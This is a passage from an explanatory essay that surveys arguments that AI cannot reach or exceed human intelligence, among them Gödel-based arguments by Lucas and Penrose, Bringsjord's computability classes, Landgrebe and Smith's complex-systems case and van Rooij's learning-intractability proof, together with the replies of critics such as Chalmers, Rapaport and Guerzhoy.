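Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to an inconsistent system, so a defender of AI could also reply that human reasoning is inconsistent. People certainly make mistakes in mathematics, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this reply. He says that if this were the argument's only flaw, people would be able to see that Gödel statements are true only because their reasoning is unsound, which he finds implausible. He has some sympathy with Penrose's view that people have a sound underlying ability, even though they sometimes make mistakes when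 using it.

To set such slips aside, both sides usually discuss an ideal mathematician with unlimited time and memory. Koellner notes that this idealisation assumes a lot. His ideal mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic, and most of those truths contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe.

The idealisation also weakens the connection with forecasts about AI. Real mathematicians write finitely many proofs in their lives, and for any finite list of proofs there is a program that prints it, though knowing this doesn't help anyone write the program in advance. A proof about what an ideal mathematician could do in unlimited time would therefore not show that computers must fall short of real mathematicians.

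### Gödel's either/or

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion. In 1951 he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever settle, or both.

Suppose that some machine can prove exactly what people can in principle prove, and that everything people can prove is true. The machine is then consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. People therefore cannot prove it either. They also cannot disprove it, because it is true. So if the mind is equivalent to a machine, there are problems that people can never solve.

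According to Koellner, Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses any machine and that people can in principle settle every mathematical question, but did not think he had proved either claim. He accepted that the mind might be equivalent to a machine that was "unable to completely understand its own functioning". Bringsjord makes Gödel sound more definite in Mind Matters News' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, where he calls the singularity a mathematical impossibility and adds that "Gödel said this is not possible." Gödel's theorem leaves open whether the mind surpasses every machine or is equivalent to one, and problems that neither people nor machines can solve would give people no advantage.

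Koellner fully formalized the argument, building on work by the logician William Reinhardt. His system has axioms for arithmetic, truth, and what an ideal mathematician can prove. The axioms are deliberately generous to opponents of mechanism. They assume that the ideal mathematician proves only truths, draws every logical consequence of what she has proved, and can prove that she can prove each of her results. Gödel's either/or is a theorem of this system.

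The claim that the mind surpasses every machine is not a theorem of the system. Reinhardt proved that the axioms are compatible with the existence of a Turing machine that proves exactly what the ideal mathematician can prove. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that they are even compatible with her knowing that such a machine exists. The axioms only prevent her from knowing which machine it is, just as someone can know that one of a thousand raffle tickets will win without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that people who confused these two kinds of knowledge thought they had refuted mechanism.

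Koellner's result covers the arguments made by Lucas in 1961 and by Penrose in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. Saving those arguments requires a plausible assumption that is not already among Koellner's axioms.

### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a different argument, which most reviewers overlooked. It does not require anyone to inspect F and see that it is sound. In simplified form, a mathematician reasons as follows:

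1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures all the methods of mathematical proof available to me.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be the system F with the extra axiom "I am F". If I am F, this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. G(F′) is therefore true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
6. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F, and F′ is supposed to capture everything I can derive from that supposition.
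7. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Because F could be any formal system, Penrose concluded that no formal system captures human mathematical reasoning. Chalmers thought this argument avoided the obvious flaws of the earlier ones. He eventually decided that the mistake was in the second step, where the mathematician takes it as certain that her own methods are sound.

Chalmers supports this with a proof, suggested to him by Daryl McCullough, that being certain of one's own consistency can lead to a contradiction even if the reasoner is not a computer. Consider a reasoner who can do basic arithmetic, draw logical consequences and reflect on what she believes. Using Gödel's method, she can construct a statement G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". If she believed G, she would believe both that she believed it and that she didn't, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. She can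 work this out. If she is also certain that her beliefs are consistent, she concludes that she doesn't believe G. But that conclusion is equivalent to G, so she now believes G, and her beliefs are inconsistent.

This proof does not require the reasoner to follow an algorithm. Chalmers therefore attributes the contradiction to the reasoner's certainty of being sound, whereas Penrose attributes it to the supposition that the mathematician is F. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

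Penrose (1996) replied that Chalmers's contradiction depends on letting the reasoner have beliefs about any subject. He restricted the argument to statements that a particular computation never halts, and imagined a reasoner who asserts all the true statements of this kind and no others. Such a reasoner can trust her own assertions without contradiction. She never has to assert "I do not believe G", because it is not a statement about whether a computation halts. Mathematicians use a similar restriction to avoid paradoxes about "the set of all sets".

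Penrose's example shows that a reasoner can consistently trust herself if she is not a computer. But no computer could do what this reasoner does, so the example doesn't show that people are like her. If the reasoner is a computer, "I never assert G" is a statement that a certain computation never halts, and the restriction no longer excludes it. At most, Penrose has shown that a mathematician cannot both be F and be entitled to complete trust in her methods when she considers that possibility. He concludes that she is not F, but a defender of AI can instead deny that she is entitled to that trust.

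Later logicians have tried to make the argument precise. This is difficult because the argument needs concepts of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability, and such concepts easily produce paradoxes. Gödel hoped that solving these paradoxes would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018) examines Penrose's argument in DTK, a formal theory that includes such concepts of truth and provability. In DTK, Gödel's either/or is again a theorem, but Penrose's argument is invalid, and the theory can neither prove nor refute either of Gödel's alternatives.

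Others have looked for a version of Penrose's argument that works. According to *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. The paper constructs a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature it calls pathological. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends two steps that Koellner rejected, but still finds the argument partly inconclusive. So far, the argument falls well short of the kind of proof that settled the halting problem.

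### Quantum processes in neurons

Penrose thinks the mind is physical, so if people can do something that no algorithm can do, the brain must use a physical process that no algorithm can simulate. He looked for this process in quantum physics and, with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, proposed that it takes place in microtubules, tiny tubes that help give neurons their structure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Penrose holds that consciousness arises from quantum processes and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics.

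Ordinary quantum computing would not be enough for this purpose. Bringsjord (2009), who sides with Penrose on the limits of computers, points out in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation* that standard quantum computers can compute only what Turing machines can, though they compute some of it surprisingly efficiently. Penrose therefore needs both new physics and evidence that neurons use it.

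Kurzweil answers both the argument from unsolvable problems and the proposal about microtubules in *The Singularity Is Near*. (A blog post by Alan, *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, reprints much of the chapter.) He points out that people can't solve problems like the halting problem in general either. People solve some cases by educated guesses and rules of thumb, and machines can do the same, often faster. His example is the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the Turing machine that writes the most 1s among those with *n* states that eventually stop. No algorithm gives the right answer for every *n*, but people and computers have found it for some small values.

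This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people can always see whether a system is consistent, but it doesn't answer Penrose's second argument, which doesn't depend on that ability.

Kurzweil replies that there is no evidence that microtubules perform quantum computing or that consciousness requires it. Even if both claims were true, he says, engineers could build machines that use quantum effects, as transistors already do. But the quantum effects in transistors are not evidence that a machine could exploit the non-computable process Penrose proposes. Kurzweil needs Chalmers's more general reply about machines that are not digital computers, but that reply gives him no way to calculate a date for the singularity.

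Kurzweil calculated that if microtubules made neurons a thousand times more complex, computers would reach the brain's capacity about nine years later than he had forecast. If they made neurons a million times more complex, the delay would be seventeen years. These figures assume that the microtubules do ordinary computation and that simulating them only takes more processing power. If Penrose were right, no amount of processing power would let a digital computer match the brain.

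Kurzweil also argues directly that thought is computable. The brain consists of matter and energy, which obey laws that mathematics can describe, and he holds that algorithms can simulate mathematics to any degree of precision. That last claim is too broad. Campero and colleagues cite work by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showing that some differential equations, the type of equation physicists usually use to state their laws, have solutions that no digital computer can compute. Nobody has shown that the brain depends on such an equation, and Campero and colleagues say that it "remains to be seen" whether brains compute anything that digital computers can't.

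Chalmers doubts that the quantum proposal would help explain even consciousness. Penrose finds it hard to see why carrying out a computation should produce inner experience, but Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to see why a quantum process in a microtubule should. He adds that readers who don't accept the arguments from Gödel's theorem have little reason to believe that physics is non-computable or that thought depends on quantum processes.

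### Bringsjord's argument from classes of machines

Bringsjord objects to the intelligence explosion itself. He classifies machines by the functions they can compute, where a function takes whole numbers as input and gives a whole number as output. These numbers can encode text, pictures or chess positions. Only a tiny fraction of all such functions are Turing-computable. Rapaport (2018), in *Comments on Bringsjord's "Logicist Remarks"*, distinguishes three classes: machines weaker than Turing machines, Turing machines and their equivalents, and hypercomputers.

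He replies to Good that "a machine at one level cannot create a machine at another level". Since AI systems are computers, every generation of their descendants will be in the same class.

Writing other programs does not let a program compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Suppose that program A writes program B. A programmer can write a third program, C, which runs A to get the text of B and then carries out B's instructions on any input. C is an ordinary program and computes everything that B computes, so B can compute only Turing-computable functions. The same is true if B writes another program, and that program writes another, because C can run the whole series, even if it lasts for a million generations.

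The proof is correct, but it depends on the fact that one Turing machine can run the program of any other. In some weaker classes of machine, no machine can run the programs of all the others, and Bringsjord's general statement is false for those classes. A program that only prints a fixed text is about as weak as a program can be, but that text may itself be a program that can do anything a Turing machine can.

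Bringsjord concludes that only speed could increase from one generation of AI to the next, and he argues that speed is not intelligence. He says nobody admires Aristotle for inventing logic quickly, or thinks Picasso better than Rembrandt because Picasso painted faster.

### Mice, Einstein and the Turing class

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers made four points against Bringsjord, the most important being that a machine's computational class doesn't determine how intelligent it is. If human minds are Turing-computable, the Turing class includes minds ranging from a mouse's to Einstein's, and nothing in Bringsjord's argument suggests that Einstein was near the top of that class. A machine could be as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond a mouse without computing any non-computable function.

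Programs in the same class can differ in what they compute, not only in speed, so the claim that only speed can increase is wrong. A program that adds numbers and a program that plays chess at world-champion level are in the same class, but the adding program will not play chess however fast it runs. Bringsjord is right that Aristotle's greatness was not due to speed, but it doesn't follow that it was due to his being in a different class.

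Chalmers also questions the claim that computers could never create a hypercomputer. The theorem covers what a computer can do with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains non-computable processes that an AI can observe and manipulate, the AI might send a computable series of instructions to a factory, which would assemble a machine that uses one of those processes. The limit on program C would not apply, because C could not simulate the new machine.

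Bringsjord also argues that AI cannot even reach the human level, because people are hypercomputers and AI systems are not. Chalmers sees little reason to believe that people are hypercomputers, since he thinks the arguments from Gödel's theorem fail. And if natural processes did give people such powers, engineers might be able to use the same processes in an artificial system.

In his 2009 paper, Bringsjord gives evidence that people are hypercomputers. He cites Descartes's prediction that no machine would ever use language as people do or act sensibly in every situation, and says it still stands. He also points out that mathematicians reason about non-computable functions and have developed a theory of hypercomputers. In the later interview, he adds that mathematicians reason about infinite sets, and that nobody can put an infinite object into an algorithm.

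But reasoning about a non-computable function is different from computing it. The proof that no program solves the halting problem is a paragraph long, and a computer can check it. Mathematicians reason about infinite sets by writing finite proofs from finitely stated axioms, not by holding the sets in their heads, and a computer can list every theorem that follows from the axioms of set theory. Bringsjord's strongest point in 2022 was practical. He asked why, if this work was algorithmic, no AI system could contribute to mathematics, but AI systems have since proved open conjectures.

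### Humans as infinite-time Turing machines

In 2012 Bringsjord and two co-authors used the idea of a hypercomputer more modestly, in arguing that belief in the singularity rests on faith. To attack Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI, they asked readers to suppose that people are information-processing machines more powerful than Turing machines, that AI uses only Turing-level processing, and that the process of creating AI is itself Turing-computable. If all three were true, AI could never reach the human level.

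Their example of a more powerful machine was the infinite-time Turing machine, which the mathematicians Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis described in 2000. It works like an ordinary Turing machine, except that it can complete infinitely many steps and then continue, so it could solve the halting problem. It would write 0 on a chosen square of its tape and then run the program one step at a time, changing the 0 to 1 if the program stopped. After infinitely many steps, it would read the square, and a 0 would mean that the program never stops.

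Bringsjord and his co-authors argued in this passage that the three suppositions are mathematically consistent, not that people really are such machines, and they concluded only that the premise of human-level AI "isn't certain". This is correct, but much weaker than saying that human-level AI is unlikely. The passage gives someone who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that all three suppositions are true no reason to put the probability of human-level AI below 99.9 per cent. To lower it substantially, they would need evidence that people have such powers, and mathematical consistency is not evidence of that. A brain that worked as these machines do would have to finish infinitely many steps in a human lifetime. Chalmers had not claimed that human-level AI was certain.

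In a published response, Michael Anissimov, a writer sympathetic to the singularity, asked what basis there was for thinking that people are more powerful than Turing machines. He argued that Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations) and decades of cognitive science suggest that the brain is in effect a massively parallel Turing machine. He attributed the opposing view to "human exceptionalism", the feeling that people have something special that no machine could duplicate, and compared it to the earlier belief that humans were separate from the animal kingdom.

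Anissimov is right to ask for evidence, but he treats Bringsjord's supposition as an assertion, though Bringsjord does assert it elsewhere. Anissimov also argues that almost all cognitive scientists believe intelligence is a collection of "fuzzy algorithms", and that by the Church–Turing thesis a Turing machine can run any algorithm. The first claim already assumes that intelligence is computable, so the thesis adds very little. That claim is also doubtful, since *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* reports that most cognitive scientists tacitly assume the opposite.

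### Wiedermann's argument

In *A computability argument against superintelligence*, the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann (2012) models minds as systems that interact with their surroundings and change over time. He concludes that such systems can compute more than an ordinary Turing machine, and that they form an infinite hierarchy which includes systems beyond the human level.

Wiedermann argues that human-level intelligence has an upper bound in a class called Σ₂. Logicians rank such classes of problems by how many times their definitions alternate between "there is" and "for every". One Σ₂ problem is whether a program stops for only finitely many inputs, which means that there is a number such that, for every larger input, the program runs for ever. Some problems in Σ₂ have a complexity that grows faster than any computable function. He concludes that even exponential growth in computing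 power could not solve them or reach superintelligence.

Wiedermann's conclusion about computing power is correct for problems that have no algorithm. But an upper bound on human intelligence does not show that people can reach it, and there is no evidence that people can solve even the easier halting problem in general. He also defines superintelligence by its place in a hierarchy of computational power, so Chalmers's point about mice and Einstein applies to him too. If minds gain power beyond a Turing machine by interacting with the world, a computer with sensors and an internet connection may gain it in the same way.

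## Abilities that may be computable but impossible to model or learn

Some critics of singularity forecasts accept that the mind is physical and don't claim that people can compute anything a Turing machine can't. They argue that an algorithm for human intelligence may exist, but nobody will be able to find it. If they are right, the processing premise is false even if the computability premise is true, because faster processors don't help without a suitable program to run.

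### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The scientist and entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith defended this view at length in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in 2022 and revised in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and answer objections to it. Their target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as general as a person's. In outline, they argue as follows:

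1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. To reproduce human intelligence, a computer would need an adequate model of the system that produces it.
3. That system is the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, which is a complex system.
4. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
5. Therefore no machine will ever achieve AGI.

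Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. They call a system whose behaviour explicit equations can capture a logic system, however many parts it has. A complex system evolves, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no fixed range of possible states. Their favourite example is conversation, in which each remark changes the context for the next and may change what the speakers are trying to do.

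Landgrebe and Smith, who describe themselves as strict materialists, say that nobody can find out a complex system's equations and starting state. More computing speed or memory therefore makes no difference to their argument. They don't claim that such a system would be uncomputable if its equations and starting state were known, and unlike Penrose, they don't propose that the brain uses a non-computable process.

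### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

Their main mathematical reason is that complex systems are not ergodic. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if the average of that quantity over one very long run equals its average over all possible runs. If X(t) is the quantity at time t and E[X] is the average over all possible runs, then

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

Rolling a die is ergodic in this sense, with a sum in place of the integral. The average will be very close to 3.5 whether one person rolls a die a million times or a million people each roll once. A long record of a single run therefore shows how the process behaves in general.

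Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler stakes all his money on each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies his wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of such gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical gambler gets about as many tails as heads. One of each multiplies his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so he loses about 5 per cent a round.

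After 100 rounds, the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake, while the median is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the stake. If every gambler started with £1,000, their mean wealth would be about £131,000, but more than half would have about £5 or less, and only about one in a hundred would have as much as the mean.

The gamble is meant to show how an average taken from data can mislead anyone who uses it to predict a particular case. Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger in machine learning. In supervised learning, a program adjusts a model to reduce its average error on a set of examples, and developers use the average error to estimate how well the model will do on future cases. This estimate is reliable only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples, with each kind of case turning up as often as it did in them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour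 and its surroundings keep changing, so no sample of past behaviour can adequately represent what people will do next.

### Non-ergodic processes that a computer can model

The gamble is a flawed illustration because it is easy to model. All the figures above come from a model of it. A computer given the results of a few hundred rounds could find both multipliers, closely estimate the chance of heads, and calculate the whole range of outcomes.

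A process can be non-ergodic and still almost perfectly predictable. Suppose someone chooses at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, then tosses it forever. The average over all possible runs is half heads, but each run is either all heads or all tails, so the process is not ergodic. Anyone who knows the set-up can predict every later toss after seeing the first.

Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble "does not generalise to real complex systems", which lack its regular patterns. The reservation is fair, but it means that non-ergodicity does not by itself make a system impossible to model. They need to show that human behaviour has another feature that does, such as rules that change in ways nobody could learn.

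Their conclusion about machine learning is also too strong. If the distribution changes, developers lose the mathematical guarantee that past performance is a good guide to the future. The model may do badly, but it may also do well if the new cases have enough in common with the old ones. Similarly, many people who learned to drive in Leeds can cope with the traffic in Naples, though nothing guarantees that they will.

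### Universal approximation

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith relies on theorems about neural networks that George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1989. A simple network of the kind they studied calculates weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a fixed curve, and combines the results using further weights. The theorems show that such networks are universal approximators, which means that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error, some network stays within that margin of the function throughout the region.

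The version that Landgrebe and Smith discuss has only one unusual requirement, which is that the fixed curve must not be a polynomial. If it were, the network's output would be a polynomial of limited degree no matter how many units the network had, and such polynomials cannot closely approximate every continuous function.

If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, the theorems seem to imply that a large enough network could produce it. Landgrebe and Smith have three objections:

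- The theorems say that a suitable network exists, not that training on a finite amount of data will find it.
- They cover a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas complex systems have open and shifting ranges of inputs.
- They assume that there is a stable function to approximate, and in a non-ergodic system there may not be one.

Even if a network that can perform a task exists, people may not be able to find it, just as a task can be computable without anyone knowing an algorithm for it.

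Their other two objections are weaker, because a function can take a person's history as part of its input. Someone may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday, but a single function can give both answers if its input includes everything that happened in between. A human life is finite and human senses have limited precision, so the range of these inputs is bounded. The function would be extremely complicated, and the serious difficulty is learning it from limited data, since nobody could collect examples of more than a minute fraction of its inputs.

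### Simulating the brain's physics

Another reply appeals to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, in his strict sense of "perfectly", so he used a universal quantum computer as his standard machine. If the brain is a finite physical system, the principle implies that a universal quantum computer can simulate it.

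In quantum mechanics, the calculation is simple to state. The operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) turns the initial state of an isolated system into its state after time t. The Hamiltonian H describes the system's energy, including how its particles interact, and ħ is a constant of nature.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture and that physics has exact models only of artificial or highly idealised systems. Even if the principle is true, they say, someone would need to specify H and the initial state for roughly 10²⁶ particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. They add that an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events, so it could not predict an open environment.

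The principle is unproved, but doubts about it don't show that AGI is impossible. The point about measurement is a good reason to give up on copying a brain particle by particle, but Chalmers's emulation argument doesn't require this, since an emulation can be approximate. People stay intelligent while the molecules in their brains move and are replaced, so their intelligence can't depend on the exact position of every molecule. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, though, and this uncertainty counts against any forecast of early brain emulation.

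The objection about prediction sets a standard that people don't meet. A chemist's brain also follows only one course of events and can't predict everything that will happen around it. If a simulation of that brain did chemistry as well as the chemist, it would have the chemist's ability, even though it would have the same difficulty predicting the future.

### Predicting a system and building one

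In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) reviews the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book and asks why AGI should need a model that predicts human behaviour exactly. They had written that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport reads this as a claim about computation time, but it makes more sense as a claim about chaos, in which small initial errors grow until the forecast is useless.

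Weather models can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but they can simulate a realistic rainy day. Similarly, an emulated brain might soon have different thoughts from the original and still be just as intelligent. Even two perfect copies of a person would start to differ once they had different experiences.

Engineers can also build things they can't fully analyse. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that can't be analysed exactly include steam engines and computers.

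Rapaport thinks that imperfect models may be enough for AGI. Landgrebe and Smith argue that self-driving cars need the reliability of mathematical proof. Human drivers don't have that reliability, and he suggests asking instead whether self-driving cars have fewer serious accidents in total. He adds that an imperfect model may even be an advantage. Following the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, he argues that anyone who tried to account for everything in the world would be too overwhelmed to act.

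Landgrebe and Smith's second step also assumes that the only way to match human intelligence is to model the system that produces it. Rapaport calls this an open question, since a program might get the same results by a different method. Many AI researchers want only the results, and would be satisfied with a program that performed somewhere within the wide range of human ability.

### Coping with novelty

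Landgrebe and Smith believe that no machine will have the human brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". They call this ability intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, which makes this argument hard to use against machines. If they are right, the brain is a physical system that copes with new situations even though nobody, including the brain's owner, has an adequate mathematical model of those situations. Coping with new situations therefore doesn't require such a model. Another physical system might be able to do it too, so Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why a computer couldn't.

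Landgrebe and Smith's best answer is that people would have to design the computer's program, which would require first understanding the brain. But the brain evolved without anyone understanding it. Similarly, developers of neural networks choose a structure and a training method, and training then sets the network's millions or billions of numerical values. The developers often can't explain how the finished network works. Landgrebe and Smith regard such a network as just another model, and an inadequate one. Researchers can test whether it is adequate for a given ability.

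The phrase "without any preparation" is misleading too. Evolution shaped human brains over hundreds of millions of years, and an adult who deals calmly with an unfamiliar emergency also has decades of experience. A newborn, who lacks that experience, can do very little. People and trained networks both use what they have already acquired to deal with something new, so the relevant comparison is how far each can go beyond it.

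Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens, so nearly every long request to a language model is new, yet models handle many of them well. AI systems have also proved open conjectures, whose proofs could not have been in the training data.

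They could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and is therefore a logic system. (They dispute much of the other evidence from AI tests, arguing that the questions had leaked into the training data.) But this reply would greatly weaken their argument against singularity forecasts, because programming also has fixed rules, and Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion can start from programming ability alone.

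### Two senses of "cannot"

Rapaport's main criticism is that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two claims. The "epistemic cannot" is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems. The "logical cannot" is that no such method can ever exist. Their conclusion depends on the logical claim, but he thinks their evidence supports only the epistemic one.

The book defines a mathematical impossibility as one that holds "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and gives the halting problem as an example. It offers no comparable proof about complex systems. Instead, it argues that a suitable method would require discoveries even more far-reaching than calculus, and cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who ruled this out. Rapaport objects that even a distinguished person's opinion about future mathematics isn't a proof. He also notes that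 the book cites a textbook on complex systems that describes them as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison fails because well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion, but no known law rules out AGI.

The confusion remains in the 2026 paper, which calls AGI mathematically impossible but answers the argument from physics by claiming only the "in-practice unobtainability" of the necessary models. What people can obtain in practice changes as their methods improve. Landgrebe and Smith could still be right without a proof, but their evidence is at most a reason to doubt forecasts with early dates, not to conclude that AGI will never be built.

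### A proof about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation. They then offer a proof that no method could learn to imitate it from data in a feasible amount of time.

Their theorem counts a problem as tractable if some algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, which is the standard mathematical definition. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that some problems in NP have no such method, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still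 open.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, trying to build a human-like AI. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution of situations paired with behaviours people might display in them. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program, within a set length limit, that behaves at least slightly like a person.

The conditions are generous. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She knows that a suitable program exists, and the theorem allows for all the programs she considers to run quickly. She needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

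The standard for success is low as well. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, her program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction is the probability of choosing a human-like behaviour by guessing, and ε(n) is a margin that can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, that n is 1,000, and that the margin is 1/n. Guessing would succeed 2 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program would need to succeed only 2.1 per cent of the time.

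The proof compares this task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives examples, each consisting of a string of bits x and a single bit y. Either some short and efficient program always predicts y correctly from x, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to find out which is true. Van Rooij and colleagues take its difficulty from Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, who proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard when the reductions between problems may use randomness. The rest of the proof is short:

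1. Suppose that a polynomial-time method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly does better than guessing, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no short program could do so.
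5. If it doesn't, there is very probably no perfect program, because M would almost certainly have found something better than guessing.
6. M would therefore provide a fast solution to an NP-hard problem. If there is no fast solution to such problems, there is no such M.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the resources needed for AI-by-Learning become astronomical as situations approach real-world complexity. They argue that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it properly. They say the same about systems meant to reproduce a single broad capacity, such as language or reasoning.

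### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two ways. They introduce it as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. They have shown that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, but they haven't shown that human behaviour is one of the difficult ones.

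Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would work for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If D were the distribution of photographs and labels, the proof would imply that no computer could feasibly learn to classify them, but in 2012 a neural network learned to do this well. The proof would also apply to the trivial task of learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

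Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning method can use this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet, for instance, had a design well suited to natural images.

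This objection is decisive against the theorem as a claim about human-like AI. A general problem can be hard even when many particular cases are easy. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a specific logic puzzle intractable because the general type of puzzle is NP-hard. Dr Ingenia's generous conditions don't answer the objection, because van Rooij and colleagues also made her task harder by requiring her method to work on every distribution.

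Van Rooij and colleagues think it matters that the distributions are restricted to those a computer can sample in polynomial time. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little. It allows distributions full of strings that no human would produce, and others in which a cryptographic function scrambles the inputs so thoroughly that nobody could learn the pattern.

Guerzhoy also considers a way to repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms with pencil and paper, so perhaps human behaviour includes examples that are as hard to learn as any. But the written steps would usually be part of the data, and they might make the algorithm much easier to learn. If a person used a secret code and the key was missing from the data, a machine couldn't learn the code, but neither could any other person, so this failure wouldn't make the machine less intelligent than people.

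He says that nobody has proved that human-like behaviour *is* feasible to learn, either. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper.

Even a repaired proof would leave other routes to a singularity open. AI-by-Learning is about imitating people, but a machine doesn't have to imitate people to outdo them at programming, because it can write a program, run it, and learn from whether it works. Van Rooij and colleagues were mainly attacking the claim that human-like AI is inevitable, and they think supporters of that claim would need a method that provably succeeds. Someone who says only that human-like AI is likely by a certain date doesn't need such a method.

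### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many results about the difficulty of computation had assumed. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a computer has checked the proof. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the NP problem of deciding whether *n* simple statements can be assigned true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the statements. According to the hypothesis, the number of steps every algorithm for 3-SAT needs grows exponentially, at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed positive number c.

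The refutation means that an algorithm can do better than this, but not that it can solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. For example, a hypothetical algorithm that took 2^√n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 statements instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That is far fewer, but it is still as many steps as there are rows in a truth table for 100 statements, and 2^√n still grows faster than any polynomial.

The theorem proved by van Rooij and colleagues still holds after the refutation because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis. It assumes only that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one. The refutation doesn't disprove that assumption or settle whether P equals NP.

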